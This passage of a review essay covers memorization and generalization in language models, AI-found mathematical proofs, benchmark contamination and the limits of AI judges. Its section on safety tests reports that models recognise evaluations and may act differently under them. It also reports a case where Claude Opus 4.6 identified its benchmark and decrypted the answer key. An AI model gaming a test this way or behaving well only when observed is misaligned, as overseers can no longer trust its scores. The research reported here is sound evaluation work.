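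If models learn procedures from these documents, then training on procedures alone should help them. *Procedural Pretraining* (2026) tested this by training models on abstract, structured data before ordinary language, code or mathematics. This improved the later training in several domains, which supports the idea that a model can learn procedures separately from the facts it applies them to.

### Memorization that depends on rules

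*Reason to Rote* found that memorizing and generalizing overlap, which is one reason recall and composition are hard to separate. The researchers trained small models on additions such as 3012 + 2473, with 5% of them labeled with wrong answers that the models could only memorize.

The models learned to add before they memorized the wrong answers. After 4,000 training steps, the main model correctly answered nearly all the additions that had wrong answers in the training data, although it had never seen the correct answers to them. It began to repeat the wrong answers only after about 5,000 steps, and even then it still computed the correct sum internally. In one of the middle layers, the researchers could read off the correct first digit about half the time, and the memorized digit replaced it only in the last layer.

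A second experiment showed that memorization relies on these calculations. Models learned who mentors whom and who has a crush on whom among invented people, then answered questions such as "Who does Adam's mentor have a crush on?" Answering correctly requires identifying the mentor first, whereas a model could repeat a memorized wrong answer by linking the question directly to the wrong name. Yet when the researchers removed the mentor's identity from the model's internal state, the model became much worse at repeating memorized wrong answers too.

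Heavy memorization can eventually make a model worse at generalizing. In the artificial-grammar experiments of *Generalization and Memorization along the Learning Trajectory*, all three models learned the grammar before they memorized particular sequences. The smallest model kept following the grammar for a million training steps, while the largest increasingly favored sequences it had seen and became worse at predicting valid new ones. Zhang and Emami saw no such decline, possibly because their models were trained much less on the repeated items.

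Models can also turn a memorized list into usable knowledge. Wu, Das and colleagues (2025), in *Rote Learning Considered Useful*, had a model memorize fictional facts with a meaningless symbol in place of the relationship, as in "Gene Finley [X] Cody Ross". They then taught it what the symbol meant by training it on ordinary questions about some of the same pairs, such as "Who is Gene Finley's mother?". The model could answer the same kind of question about the other pairs, which it had seen only with the symbol, even when the researchers reworded the questions or asked them in another language.

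More thorough memorization made this easier. In a test with 100 invented authors, the researchers used 50 of the facts to teach the model what the symbol meant. The model then answered 35% of reworded questions correctly if it had gone through the list three times beforehand, and 98% if it had gone through it 20 times. After 20 passes, a single example was enough to reach 76%. Generalizing to new questions about old facts falls short of composition, but it shows that a model can later use memorized material in ways its first training never demonstrated.

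### Does reinforcement learning teach new combinations?

A model that learns by imitating human text is limited by what that text contains. Reinforcement learning instead rewards the model's own successful attempts, and one of those might combine skills in a way that no text does. Some researchers think reinforcement learning mainly makes a model more likely to give answers it could already produce, while others think it teaches new combinations of old skills.

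*Tracing the Representation Geometry of Language Models from Pretraining to Post-training* (Li, Agrawal and colleagues, 2025) provides some support for the first view. The researchers examined an 8-billion-parameter model after each stage of post-training. Training on demonstrations and preferences spread the model's internal representations over more dimensions. Reinforcement learning on answers that a program can check concentrated them in fewer dimensions, which increased the model's reward but made its output less varied. This fits the results for OLMo 2, whose answers moved further from the requested distributions at the same stage.

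A common way to test whether an ability is new is to give a model many attempts at the same problem. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds is:

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k

A model that solves a problem in only 1% of its attempts has a 92% chance of solving it at least once in 256 attempts. If reinforcement learning raises that success rate to 90%, the model becomes far more useful, but it could already solve the problem before the training. The training may even remove abilities. If it lowers the success rate on another problem from 1% to zero, the model will never solve that problem, however many attempts it gets.

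The second view is more plausible for problems with several steps. Suppose a solution combines five familiar steps and the model takes each one correctly 10% of the time. It will get all five right once in 100,000 attempts on average, so all of 256 attempts will almost certainly fail. If training raises the success rate for each step to 90%, the model will solve the problem in 59% of single attempts. The model has learned no new step and could in principle have found the solution before that training, but in practice nobody would have seen it do so.

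Part of the disagreement is therefore about what counts as new. A test with a few hundred attempts may not distinguish a model that rarely gives a certain answer from one that cannot give it. A model could also lose variety on most problems and still learn a useful combination for some of them, so less varied output does not settle whether it can produce something new. A better test would compare the model before and after reinforcement learning on tasks whose parts appear in the training data but whose combination does not.

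### The Navier–Stokes proof

The strongest evidence that models can go beyond familiar answers comes from mathematics in 2026. The Navier–Stokes equations describe how liquids and gases flow. One of the Millennium Prize Problems, each of which carries a million-dollar prize from the Clay Mathematics Institute, is whether a smooth flow can break down, for example by reaching infinite speed. On September 8, OpenAI published a proof that a smooth flow can break down. According to Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math’s $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* (2026), 10,000 AI agents directed by OpenAI's mathematicians found the proof, using a model that was not publicly available. The search took 88 hours, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI says it has cracked one of math’s ‘Millennium Problems’* (2026). Lean, a program that checks every logical step of a proof, confirmed the result.

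The theorem concerns a fluid that starts at rest and then moves under a smooth outside force. Its total energy stays finite, but its highest speed grows without limit as time t approaches 1. *Self-similar swirl between contracting porous walls* (2026) explains that this settles the versions of the prize problem that allow an outside force, but not those without one. Lei and Ren (2026), in *A Simplified Proof of Finite-time Blowup of Navier-Stokes with Smooth Forcing*, state how fast the speed must grow:

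highest speed ≥ c / (1 − t)^((1 + δ)/2)

Here c is a positive constant and δ is a positive number below 1/200. When the time remaining shrinks by a factor of 100, this lower bound rises by a factor of slightly more than 10.

The construction starts with a swirling flow that is symmetric around an axis and becomes infinitely fast at one point. This flow would satisfy the equations only if the outside force also became infinite, which the problem does not allow. The proof therefore adds rapid pulses to the flow, designed so that their average effect cancels the part of the force that would become infinite and leaves a smooth force.

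Lei and Ren, mathematicians at Fudan University, have worked through this argument in three papers. In the first, *Finite-Time Blowup for Navier-Stokes with Smooth Forcing, Part I* (2026), they call OpenAI's work "a major advance" and claim no original mathematics of their own. They give a simplified proof and identify two ideas in it that they take from OpenAI. One is a way to change the swirling flow in one region without disturbing it elsewhere, by making five running totals cancel. The other is a set of conditions under which two families of pulses are enough to cancel the unwanted part of the force.

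They were able to replace much of the rest. The original proof corrects its errors in a long series of steps, each leaving a smaller error for the next. Lei and Ren solve for the corrections together within each range of scales and leave out three stages of the original construction. This suggests that the two ideas they kept matter more than the particular route the agents took.

People had also already used outside forces to make related equations break down. Lei and Ren's *Finite-Time Blowup for Navier-Stokes with Smooth Forcing, Part II* (2026) cites a 2024 paper on a similar breakdown for flow through porous material, and another on a modified form of the Navier–Stokes equations with a less smooth force. The agents made the approach work for the full equations with a smooth force, which nobody had done in public before.

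### Multiplying matrices

The second result concerns matrix multiplication, one of the most common operations in computing. Multiplying two n-by-n tables of numbers in the usual way takes about n³ steps. In 1969, Volker Strassen found a way to multiply two 2-by-2 tables with seven multiplications instead of eight. Applied repeatedly to blocks of larger tables, his method takes about n^2.81 steps. The smallest possible exponent is called ω. It cannot be less than 2, because a program has to read all n² entries. Many researchers expected it to be exactly 2.

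In October 2026, OpenAI published a proof that ω, the exponent of matrix multiplication, is at most 9/4. The best earlier bound was about 2.371 (Pass, *Matrix Multiplication from Polynomial Packings*, 2026). On November 24, OpenAI released a second proof, part of which a program has checked, that ω is exactly 9/4, so no method can do better. This result contradicts the long-standing conjecture that ω is 2 (Maier, *Matrix Multiplication Has an Exponent of 9/4, OpenAI Claims, and Not 2*, 2026). With an exponent of 9/4, doubling the size of very large matrices increases the work of multiplying them by a factor of about 4.8, compared with close to 4 under the conjecture.

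For decades, most progress had come from refining a method that starts from an identity published in 1990. OpenAI's proof starts instead from the multiplication of polynomials, such as 1 + 2z + 5z². Pass gives a version of the main step that is possible to follow without specialist knowledge. Suppose we need to multiply one polynomial A by each of c + 1 others, P₁ to P₍c+1₎. Instead of doing c + 1 multiplications, we multiply A by c mixtures of neighboring polynomials:

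Eⱼ = Pⱼ − zPⱼ₊₁

If we shift the results by suitable powers of z and add them up, everything in the middle cancels:

AE₁ + zAE₂ + … + z^(c−1)AE₍c₎ = AP₁ − z^c AP₍c+1₎

When c is large enough, the two remaining terms do not overlap, so we can read off AP₁ and then work out the other products one by one. This gives c + 1 products from c multiplications, but it saves no work overall because each mixture is slightly longer than the original polynomials. To save work, we can use the gap between the two remaining terms, which has room for part of another product. This gives c + 2 results from c multiplications.

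Pass builds this step into a full method for multiplying matrices. For a given c, it can achieve any exponent above:

(3/2) × log(1 + 3/(c − 1)) / log(1 + 2/c)

With c = 2 the exponent is 3, no better than the usual method. With c = 10 it is about 2.367, below the earlier record, and with c = 100 it is about 2.261. As c grows, the ratio of the logarithms approaches 3/2, so the exponent approaches 9/4. The method is useless in practice because the tables would have to be enormous before it saved any time.

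The experts who rewrote the proof largely agree on where its parts came from. Pass takes the polynomial step from OpenAI, whose version gets three results from one multiplication. The original proof then used a theory Strassen developed in the 1980s, which establishes the exponent without giving an algorithm. Pass replaces that theory with an explicit recursive method, and Shpilka's *Exposition of OpenAI’s Matrix Multiplication in Exponent 9/4 (and an explicit algorithm)* (2026) also gives an algorithm.

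Doğan, Lysikov and colleagues (2026), in *Tensor value and the 9/4 bound for matrix multiplication*, likewise describe the proof as combining new polynomial constructions with Strassen's theory. They replace part of that theory with a variant of an older tool but keep the polynomial constructions. These constructions are probably the central new idea, since both Pass and Doğan and colleagues still need them after dropping much of the original argument.

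The proof is a clear case of composition, since it joins a new construction to established theory. It is also hard to explain as a return to common training examples. The mathematical literature contained many refinements of the 1990 identity and many statements that ω was probably 2, and the proofs departed from both. But outsiders cannot search the training data of OpenAI's models, so they cannot use Wang's or Ruis's methods to measure how far these proofs are from the nearest training text.

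### The dispute over credit

A proof checker can confirm that an argument is valid, but it can't show who thought of it. This matters for the Navier–Stokes proof because people disagree about where its method came from. *OpenAI Says 10,000 AI Agents Solved $1M Maths Problem* (Tech Times UK, 2026) reports that researchers at New York University and Anthropic allege OpenAI used leaked details of their research. *Why would you ruin your career?* (Live Science, September 2026) gives both sides. The mathematician Tristan Buckmaster says OpenAI took up the method after hearing about unpublished work by Buckmaster and Levent Alpöge of Anthropic. OpenAI denies having seen that work. It also says that the prompts Buckmaster had typed into its coding tool over the previous two months could not have influenced its model.

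The published record does not settle the matter. Lei and Ren cite 2026 manuscripts by Buckmaster on the breakdown of two related sets of fluid equations under a smooth force. These manuscripts show that Buckmaster was working on closely related problems, but not what OpenAI knew or when.

What the proof shows about AI depends on how the method was chosen. If people at OpenAI chose it because they had heard it was promising, the agents deserve credit for carrying out a very difficult plan, but less for thinking of it. If the agents arrived at the method without such a hint, they also deserve credit for choosing a productive approach when many others had failed. In both cases, they had to produce a complete proof when none was public.

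Alpöge and Buckmaster have since proved that the equations can break down with no outside force. In *Unforced Euler singularity, unforced Navier-Stokes singularity...* (November 2026), Terence Tao describes their work as heavily AI-assisted. Their solution repeats the same pattern at ever smaller scales, and its speed grows at the slowest rate that a breakdown allows, slightly slower than in OpenAI's solution. People and models working together therefore reached a related result with a different kind of solution.

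### Search and checking

These proofs show that models can produce something new despite the pull toward frequent examples. They don't show that the pull has disappeared, because producing them was very different from giving a single answer to a riddle. If all 10,000 agents worked for the full 88 hours, they spent 880,000 hours on Navier–Stokes, or about 100 years for one agent. A search of that size can succeed even if nearly every attempt goes back to a familiar method that doesn't work. We also can't learn much from successful searches about how many others failed.

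A large search is only useful if someone can recognize a success. Suppose one attempt in 100,000 contains a correct new proof, so that a million attempts produce about ten. A reliable proof checker will pick out those ten and reject the rest. A reviewer who accepts 1% of the wrong attempts will approve about 10,000 of them along with the ten correct ones, and the wrong ones may well look more familiar than the correct ones.

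## What does a test score show when the training data resembles the test?

A test score supports a claim about future use only if the test fairly samples what that use requires. Researchers call this property validity. Mathematicians checked the proofs of 2026 themselves, so they did not need a test score to accept them. For most tasks, though, the main evidence about a model is its score on a benchmark, a fixed set of questions that many researchers share.

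### How an accurate score can mislead

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a model answers 90% of familiar items correctly and 50% of unfamiliar ones, where "familiar" means that the training data contain a close counterpart. If 95% of the items on a test are familiar, the model scores:

0.95 × 90% + 0.05 × 50% = 88%

Someone then uses the model for work in which only 20% of the tasks are familiar. Its accuracy there is:

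0.20 × 90% + 0.80 × 50% = 58%

Nobody has cheated, and 88% is the correct score. The mistake is to expect the same figure for work with a different mix of tasks. A test like this can also favor the wrong model:

| Model | Familiar items | Unfamiliar items | Test score | Accuracy in use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 90% | 50% | 88% | 58% |
| A, after more practice on familiar material | 98% | 50% | 95.6% | 59.6% |
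| B | 86% | 80% | 85.7% | 81.2% |

The extra practice adds almost eight points to model A's test score but less than two to its accuracy in use. Model B has the lowest test score but is by far the best choice for the work. To see this, a buyer would need separate accuracies for familiar and novel tasks, and the share of familiar tasks in the work.

SWE-bench Verified, for years the standard test of AI programming, had problems of this kind. It consists of 500 real bug reports from open-source Python projects, and a model must fix each one with code that passes tests it cannot see. Epoch AI, a research group, points out that an experienced engineer could make about 90% of the fixes in under an hour. A high score is therefore much stronger evidence that a model can make small repairs than that it can handle larger projects.

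The tasks were also familiar to the models. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports that every leading model the company tested could reproduce the original fix or exact details of the problem for at least some tasks. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks OpenAI had judged almost impossible. One of these required a setting called "edit_only", which the task description did not ask for, and the model's reasoning showed that it remembered the setting from a later version of the software. *Beyond Passing Tests* (2026), a review of research on AI-written code, cites a study in which models had to name the faulty file from the bug report alone. They were right up to 76% of the time on SWE-bench Verified and up to 53% on other projects.

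OpenAI stopped reporting the score and recommended a newer test, SWE-bench Pro, on which models showed much less recall. It later withdrew that recommendation. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates from an audit that about 30% of the newer test's tasks are broken, for instance because the hidden tests reject correct solutions or accept incomplete ones. The best models' scores on it had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. If 30% of the tasks are broken, a score of 80% must include passes on some of them. The newer test had less contamination (overlap between the test and the training data), but that was not enough to make it valid.

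### Duplicates with different wording

Developers try to remove test items from their training data, a step they call decontamination. Most methods look for shared strings of text. GPT-3's developers, for example, searched for sequences of 13 words that also occurred in a test. This catches copies but misses semantic duplicates, which share a test item's task or solution but not its wording. For example, MBPP, a set of basic Python exercises, includes the task of writing a function that flattens a list containing other lists. Olmo 3's training data include a function that does the same job with a different name and method, so a search for shared text misses it.

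Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues (2026), in *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization*, searched for such duplicates in all of Olmo 3's post-training data and a random 1% of its pretraining data, about 260 gigabytes of text. They used a model that turns each passage into a list of numbers, with similar numbers for similar content. For every test problem, they took the closest 0.1% of passages in each of five datasets and had Gemini 3 Flash judge 100 of them. A passage counted as a duplicate if it posed the same task, posed a more general one, or supplied the key idea. Gemini 3 Pro then rechecked the matches.

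The researchers found at least one duplicate for 76% of the problems in CodeForces, a set of competitive programming tasks, and for every problem in MBPP. They consider these figures lower bounds because they searched only 1% of the pretraining data and their first judge missed many duplicates in a hand-labeled sample. But that judge also accepted up to 5.5% of non-duplicate pairs. At that rate, 100 unrelated passages would produce about five false matches, and one is enough to mark a problem as duplicated. The 76% figure therefore depends heavily on how well the second judge removed these errors.

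Flattening a list is ordinary programming, and any large collection of code will contain many examples of it. The MBPP duplicates are therefore of little concern to someone who needs a model for ordinary programming, but they matter more when people take the score as evidence that a model can work out solutions it has not seen.

Decontamination removed few of these duplicates. The researchers reproduced the methods developers described for GPT-3, GPT-4, Claude Opus 4.5 and Olmo 3, along with three other standard techniques. No single method removed more than 6.5% of the duplicates. Together, they removed 10.9% for CodeForces and 0.6% for MBPP.

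At least 49.5% of the test puzzles in ZebraLogic, a set of logic-grid puzzles, appeared word for word in the data for Olmo 3's last training stage. During that stage, the model's reported score on ZebraLogic rose from 28.4% to 32.9%. The Olmo team has since corrected the data. Outsiders could find the mistake only because the team publishes its training data, so the mistake doesn't show that Olmo 3 is worse than models whose training data is private.

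### Gains that stay within one benchmark

To test whether duplicates raise scores, Spiesberger and colleagues split each of three benchmarks in half. They trained Olmo 3 further on duplicates of one half, then tested it on the original items from both halves. They also tested it on a related benchmark to see whether any improvement carried over. The third of the split benchmarks, MuSR, consists of long murder mysteries with two suspects each.

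| Benchmark | Training material | Half with duplicates | Other half | Related benchmark |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MuSR | None | – | 66.0% | 28.3% |
| | Exact copies | 87.9% | 87.3% | 27.7% |
| | Same plots, rewritten stories | 85.8% | 86.2% | 29.3% |
| MBPP | None | – | 46.4% | 55.3% |
| | Exact copies | 63.0% | 48.8% | 49.2% |
| | Semantic duplicates | 55.1% | 53.6% | 67.0% |
| ZebraLogic | None | – | 36.9% | 50.1% |
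| | Exact copies | 48.4% | 43.4% | 49.5% |
| | Reworded puzzles | 39.2% | 36.2% | 49.3% |

The model improved by about 20 points on MuSR mysteries it had never seen in any form, but not on the related benchmark, another set of detective stories. The researchers call this pattern shallow generalization. It undermines the common safeguard of keeping some test items secret and treating success on them as proof of general ability. A model can do well on secret items because it has practiced on others produced in the same way.

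The other two benchmarks fit the pattern less well. Reworded ZebraLogic puzzles hardly helped, and heavily altered ones made the model worse on both halves. Training on semantic duplicates of MBPP exercises also raised the score on HumanEval, a related benchmark, from 55.3% to 67.0%. Seeing different solutions to the same exercises apparently helped the model with programming in general.

These experiments used far more duplicates than a model would normally meet, so the researchers also estimated a realistic rate. About 40% of the passages in the closest 0.1% for an MBPP problem were duplicates of it:

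0.40 × 0.001 = 0.0004, or 4 in every 10,000 training examples

They then trained three models on 10,000 examples, including 500 duplicates of MuSR mysteries, four for each of 125. After ten passes through the data, accuracy on the other 125 mysteries was higher than without the duplicates, by 11.4 points for Olmo 3 and Qwen3.5-9B and by 9.9 points for Qwen3-8B.

The "realistic" duplication rate comes from MBPP, but the test was on MuSR, for which the researchers had found no duplicates in Olmo 3's data. Because they duplicated 125 mysteries at once, one training example in 20 was a murder mystery. Olmo 3 showed no gain on the unseen mysteries halfway through training, and part of its later advantage arose because the model trained without duplicates got worse.

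The evidence that the gains do not transfer is also weak. Olmo 3 scored 28% on the detective stories used for comparison, where guessing gives about 24%, so the stories may have been too hard to show an improvement. Qwen3-8B, which had the same training, improved on them slightly. The benchmark paired with ZebraLogic consists of science questions, which have little to do with logic puzzles.

The researchers also trained Olmo 3 on the non-duplicate passages closest to the test items, and its scores did not rise. For MuSR, however, even the closest of these passages were nothing like murder mysteries, so the result doesn't show whether the model needed duplicates of particular mysteries or only some practice with mysteries of that type. Either way, the score makes the model look better at general reasoning than it is.

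A high score alone does not show whether a model was trained on the test. *On The Fragility of Benchmark Contamination Detection in Reasoning Models* (2025) compares three versions of one small model. The version trained on 15,000 clean examples averaged 42.5% on six benchmarks. The version trained on 10,000 clean examples plus three copies of those benchmarks averaged 53.3%, but the version trained on 1.2 million clean examples averaged 61.2%.

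### Rewording the question

Where the training data are private, outsiders need indirect checks. *Learned or Memorized?*, published in April 2026, tests whether a model's performance collapses when a question looks slightly less familiar. For tasks described in words, a program paraphrases the description in five increasingly different ways. For tasks that start from code, it renames more and more of the variables. The measure is the largest fall from one version to the next:

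sensitivity = the largest value of (performance on version k − performance on version k + 1)

If a model scores 0.90, 0.85, 0.30 and 0.25 on successive versions, its sensitivity is 0.55, the drop from 0.85 to 0.30. The measure is based on the idea that recall fails suddenly when the cue changes, while a general ability declines gradually.

Across eight open code models and 19 benchmarks, the clearest warning was StarCoder's sensitivity of about 0.8 on APPS, a set of programming problems. The method seems to have worked here, because StarCoder's training data included APPS. But the training data also included CodeContest, another of the benchmarks, and StarCoder's sensitivity on it was much lower, so the method can miss a benchmark that is known to be in the training data.

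High sensitivity can also mean that a model barely understands a task and succeeds only when the wording suits it. All the models were more sensitive when writing tests for programs than when writing the programs themselves, probably because writing tests is harder. Low sensitivity is ambiguous too, because a model that fails every version cannot score any lower, and one that was trained on an item very often may have learned to recognize it in many forms.

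The last possibility may apply to Defects4J, a collection of real Java bugs that many researchers suspect is in the training data. Sensitivity on it was only 0.2 to 0.4, compared with 0.5 to 0.8 on other bug-fixing benchmarks. Yet *A Metamorphic Testing Approach to Diagnosing Memorization in LLM-Based Program Repair* (2026) found that other models, including Claude 3.7 Sonnet and GPT-4o, did significantly worse on Defects4J when the programs were rewritten with the same bugs. Their performance did not drop consistently on GitBug-Java, a less familiar collection. Renaming variables may have been too small a change to disrupt what the models remembered.

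Rewording a test question can reveal that a model depends on particular words, but it cannot rule out that the training data contained semantic duplicates of the question (the same problem in different words). The reworded question is itself a semantic duplicate, so a model that learned the solution from differently worded training examples will still pass.

### Fresh versions of old problems

A stronger check changes the answer as well as the wording. In *VeRA*, Cheng, Liu and colleagues (2026) had GPT-5 turn each problem into a template, a program that fills in new numbers and names, and a program that calculates the answer. The second program had to produce the original answer when given the original numbers. The new problems therefore need the same kind of calculation, but memorizing the original answer doesn't help solve them.

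They compared 16 models, including GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3 Pro, on original and fresh problems from four sources. AIME is an American high-school mathematics competition, and GSM8K is a widely used set of grade-school problems. Beyond-AIME is at least as hard as AIME but less well known.

| Source | Difficulty and circulation | Original problems | Fresh versions |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | Easy, very widely used | 94.9% | 95.2% |
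| Beyond-AIME | Hard, less widely used | 58.3% | 57.3% |
| AIME 2025 | Hard, widely used | 79.2% | 72.1% |
| AIME 2024 | Hard, widely used for longer | 84.5% | 70.3% |

All 16 models did worse on the fresh versions of both AIME sets. Accuracy hardly fell on Beyond-AIME, which suggests that the new numbers hadn't simply made the problems harder. The drop was about twice as large for AIME 2024 as for AIME 2025, which is consistent with models having seen the older problems more often. Variants written by Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 gave the same pattern.

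Some models' scores fell more than others. GLM-4.6 went from a tie for fourth place to twelfth on the 2024 problems, and MiniMax M2's score fell 29 points. Someone who chose a model by its original score could easily have chosen badly.

Cheng and colleagues give a range of 11.4 to 17.0 points for the drop on AIME 2024, but this margin of error covers only variation between models, not between problems. Each year has only 30 problems, and competition authors choose numbers that allow a neat solution. A few problems that become awkward with new numbers could therefore account for part of the difference between the years.

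Some errors look as if the model was recalling a method. For example, one model stopped its analysis after four cases, which was right for the original numbers but not for the new ones. But only the developers could confirm that the problems were in the training data.

A model cannot answer fresh versions of a question by repeating a stored answer, but it may still succeed because it is familiar with the type of problem and can apply a well-practiced procedure to the new numbers. The altered riddles and puzzles are harder in this respect because the usual method no longer works. The approach is also limited to questions whose answers a program can calculate, which excludes most proofs and nearly all open-ended research.

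### Problems published after training

Another way to avoid contamination is to use problems that did not exist when the developer collected the training data. *BioStudyBench* (2026) tests models on biomedical papers that first became public after June 2026, the latest knowledge cutoff among the eight models it covers. It excluded 95 candidate papers because earlier versions had appeared online. Telling a model to ignore what it learned after a certain date does not achieve the same thing, because models still use the later knowledge.

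A model can score much higher on questions whose answers may have been in its training data. *Wisdom of LLM Crowds* (2026) tested models on forecasting questions, where a model trained after the event may already know the outcome. Models were between 5 and 26 percentage points more accurate on questions settled before their training cutoff than on questions settled after it. Their ranking on all 208 questions had a correlation of only 0.53 with their ranking on the 94 questions settled later.

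Such tests soon go out of date. The cutoffs of leading models are now in mid-2026, so only a few months of problems are new to all of them, as *Beyond Passing Tests* points out. A cutoff date can also be misleading. Nemotron 3 Ultra's pretraining data end in September 2025, but its post-training data run to May 2026. The review found no stated cutoff for models from DeepSeek, Qwen and Z.ai, although *BioStudyBench* lists dates for models from all three.

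Researchers often treat a drop in accuracy on material published after a model's training cutoff as a sign of contamination. *Test of Time* (Zhang, Dev and colleagues, 2025) shows how much this drop depends on the form of the questions. The researchers had a model write 1,643 multi-step questions based on mathematics and physics papers published over 26 months. Eight models did no worse on questions from papers published after their cutoffs, and on average did 2.2 points better. The researchers then removed words from the abstracts of some of the same papers and asked three models to fill the gaps. Accuracy fell after the cutoff for all three, by 0.7 to 2.3 points. On a similar set of papers from earlier research, the drop was 3.5 to 5.3 points.

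The papers were equally likely to be in the training data in both cases, so the lack of a drop on the multi-step questions cannot show that a model never saw them. It may show that having seen them did not help, which is what matters for the score on those questions. This also limits what we can conclude from *InteractBench* (2026), a programming test on which six models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5, showed no sudden drop on newer problems.

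Factors other than date can help explain a drop in scores on newer material. On *AssayBench* (2026), a test about biological experiments, Gemini 3 Pro did worse on recent studies, but how often a study had been cited largely explained the difference. The pull toward frequent examples would predict this, because text about frequently cited studies is more common. The leading models still did better than weaker ones on the newest studies, which suggests that they were not relying on memory alone.

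A reliable publication date can rule out that a model saw the test item itself, but the item may still resemble earlier ones. A competition problem from last week may need the same trick as a hundred older problems, and a new biology paper may repeat a familiar experiment on another gene.

### Safety tests and recognized situations

Safety tests raise the same issue, though they measure behavior instead of accuracy. Developers put a model in scenarios where it could do harm, for example by helping with a crime or deceiving its user, and record how often it does. They want to know how it will behave in situations that nobody has written a test for.

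Suppose a model behaves badly in 1% of the scenarios it recognizes and 10% of those it doesn't. On a test where it recognizes 95% of the scenarios, its failure rate is 1.45%. In use, where it recognizes 5% of the situations, its failure rate is 9.55%, more than six times as high.

Recent models are fairly good at recognizing tests. In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) gave 746 transcripts, some from tests and some from real use, to 12 models and asked them which were which. They measured the chance that a model rates a random test transcript as more test-like than a random real one, so guessing would score 0.5. The models scored between 0.76 and 0.89, and the newest models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google each scored higher than the same company's older ones. Many published benchmarks were easy to identify.

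These figures measure how well models can tell tests from real use when asked. They do not measure how often a model considers the question unprompted, or whether it then acts differently. The real transcripts came from public collections, which may differ from what companies see in practice. But the ability does not depend entirely on being asked. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) describes six models whose internal activity alone let a simple classifier separate test prompts from real ones, though far from perfectly.

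A model's behavior can also change with how the prompt describes the task. In *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability*, Nayan, Sampath Kumar and colleagues (2026) gave one model 2,587 tasks, each described once as real and once as hypothetical. The model refused outright 16.5% of the time when the task was real and 10.7% when it was hypothetical, although most of the difference was made up by ambiguous answers rather than compliance. They also gave 35 models a set of harmful requests. On average, the models complied with 18.0% of the plain requests, 13.2% when the prompt mentioned that someone would grade the answer, and 12.2% when it described the situation as real.

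In the last two figures, a claim that the situation was real reduced compliance slightly more, which contradicts the simple idea that models behave well only when someone is watching. The figures do show that a safety score obtained with one wording may not hold for another. Most of the models tested were small open ones, so the effect may be larger or smaller in leading models.

Much of what looked like recognizing tests was recognizing their format. Gemma 2 9B scored 0.68 at telling test conversations from real ones, but 0.51, close to guessing, when both had the same formats. Nayan and colleagues also compared different measures of test awareness. A model's ability to identify tests correlated strongly with its resistance to the framing of harmful requests (−0.79). None of the other 14 correlations was statistically significant, so no single score for test awareness is a reliable guide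 to how safely a model will behave in use.

It makes little difference to a test's validity whether a model concludes that it is being tested or merely finds the scenario familiar. The examples developers use to train models to refuse harmful requests may resemble published safety tests. If shallow generalization occurs here as it did with the murder mysteries, a model could behave well on secret items from the same test and still fail in a different kind of situation. It could fail this way without intending to deceive anyone. This is an inference, because Spiesberger and colleagues did not study safety training.

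In at least one case, a model worked out which published test it was taking and obtained the answers, according to OECD's *Claude Opus 4.6 Outsmarts AI Benchmark by Decrypting Answer Key* (2026). Even alarming behavior can have a tiny effect on a score. When Anthropic found three more answers that the model had reached in unintended ways on this test, it corrected the score from 83.97% to 83.73%.

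### Does it matter if the models are useful anyway?

Spiesberger and colleagues raise the objection that the argument about test scores may seem academic, since millions of people get real work done with these models. Developers may not need a model that can handle unfamiliar tasks if they can put every common task into the training data. The researchers accept this point, but say developers should then disclose that their tests and training data overlap. They also doubt that filling in between known examples, however well a model does it, is always as good in practice as handling something truly different.

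The objection is right about much everyday use. If 95% of someone's tasks are familiar, the 88% in the first example is the figure that person needs. Success in practice is also better evidence than a benchmark in one way, because it comes from people's actual tasks.

But a record of satisfied users has its own bias. People stop using models for tasks the models do badly, so the record contains mostly tasks that suited the model. It also contains mostly tasks where a failure is easy to see, such as when a program crashes or a customer complains.

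A company that uses model A for routine programming may therefore be right to trust it. But if the company also uses it for research that nobody has done before, the model's accuracy on that work may be closer to 58% than to 88%, and there may be no crash or complaint to reveal the difference.

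## Can AI judges assess novel work?

AI judges do not yet assess novel work reliably. In the most direct test so far, they tended to rate research questions written by a model as less obvious than questions from real papers, while human experts preferred the papers' questions. The experts often disagreed with each other, so it is hard to say how wrong the judges were.

### Why novel work is the hard case

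People use AI judges because expert assessment is slow and expensive. *Neither Valid nor Reliable?* (Chehbouni, Haddou and colleagues, 2025) identifies four assumptions behind the practice: that AI judges can stand in for people, are capable evaluators, can handle large volumes, and save money. The first assumption has some support for ordinary work. *LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 134 studies and found that, where studies compared AI judges with experts, the two often agreed moderately to strongly, though agreement varied a lot between tasks.

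Chehbouni and colleagues add that researchers have mostly checked whether AI judges are consistent and have paid less attention to whether they are valid. For example, a judge that always rates longer proposals as more novel is consistent but not valid.

An AI judge of novel work has no correct answer to compare the work with. It has also been trained on much the same text as the model that wrote the work, so it may miss the same errors. It may also lack the material it needs to check the work. *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot* (Kumar, Pothuneedi and Bandak, 2026) describes a case in which an assistant said that the passages it had retrieved did not give the cost of adding a second floor to a house. A judge that read only this answer found nothing wrong in three attempts. When it also read the passages, it pointed out that one of them gave a price range.

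Using a better judge did not make up for leaving out the source text. On a test where guessing scores 0.5, the best of three judges scored 0.587 without the text, while the worst scored 0.775 with it. A judge assessing novelty would need the earlier literature, because a proposal alone cannot show whether someone has already carried it out.

Giving an AI judge a model answer can make it less precise when many different answers are acceptable. Kumar and colleagues found that a model answer helped on questions with a single answer. In news summarization, however, adding a correct summary removed 82% of the precision the judge had gained from reading the article. Research proposals are more like summaries, since many different ones can be good.

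### Research questions from models and papers

*On the Limits of LLM-as-Judge for Scientific Novelty Assessment* (Sinhahajari, Majumder and Poria, 2026) tested AI judges on research questions, which are easier to assess than full proposals because the judge does not have to evaluate a method or predict its results.

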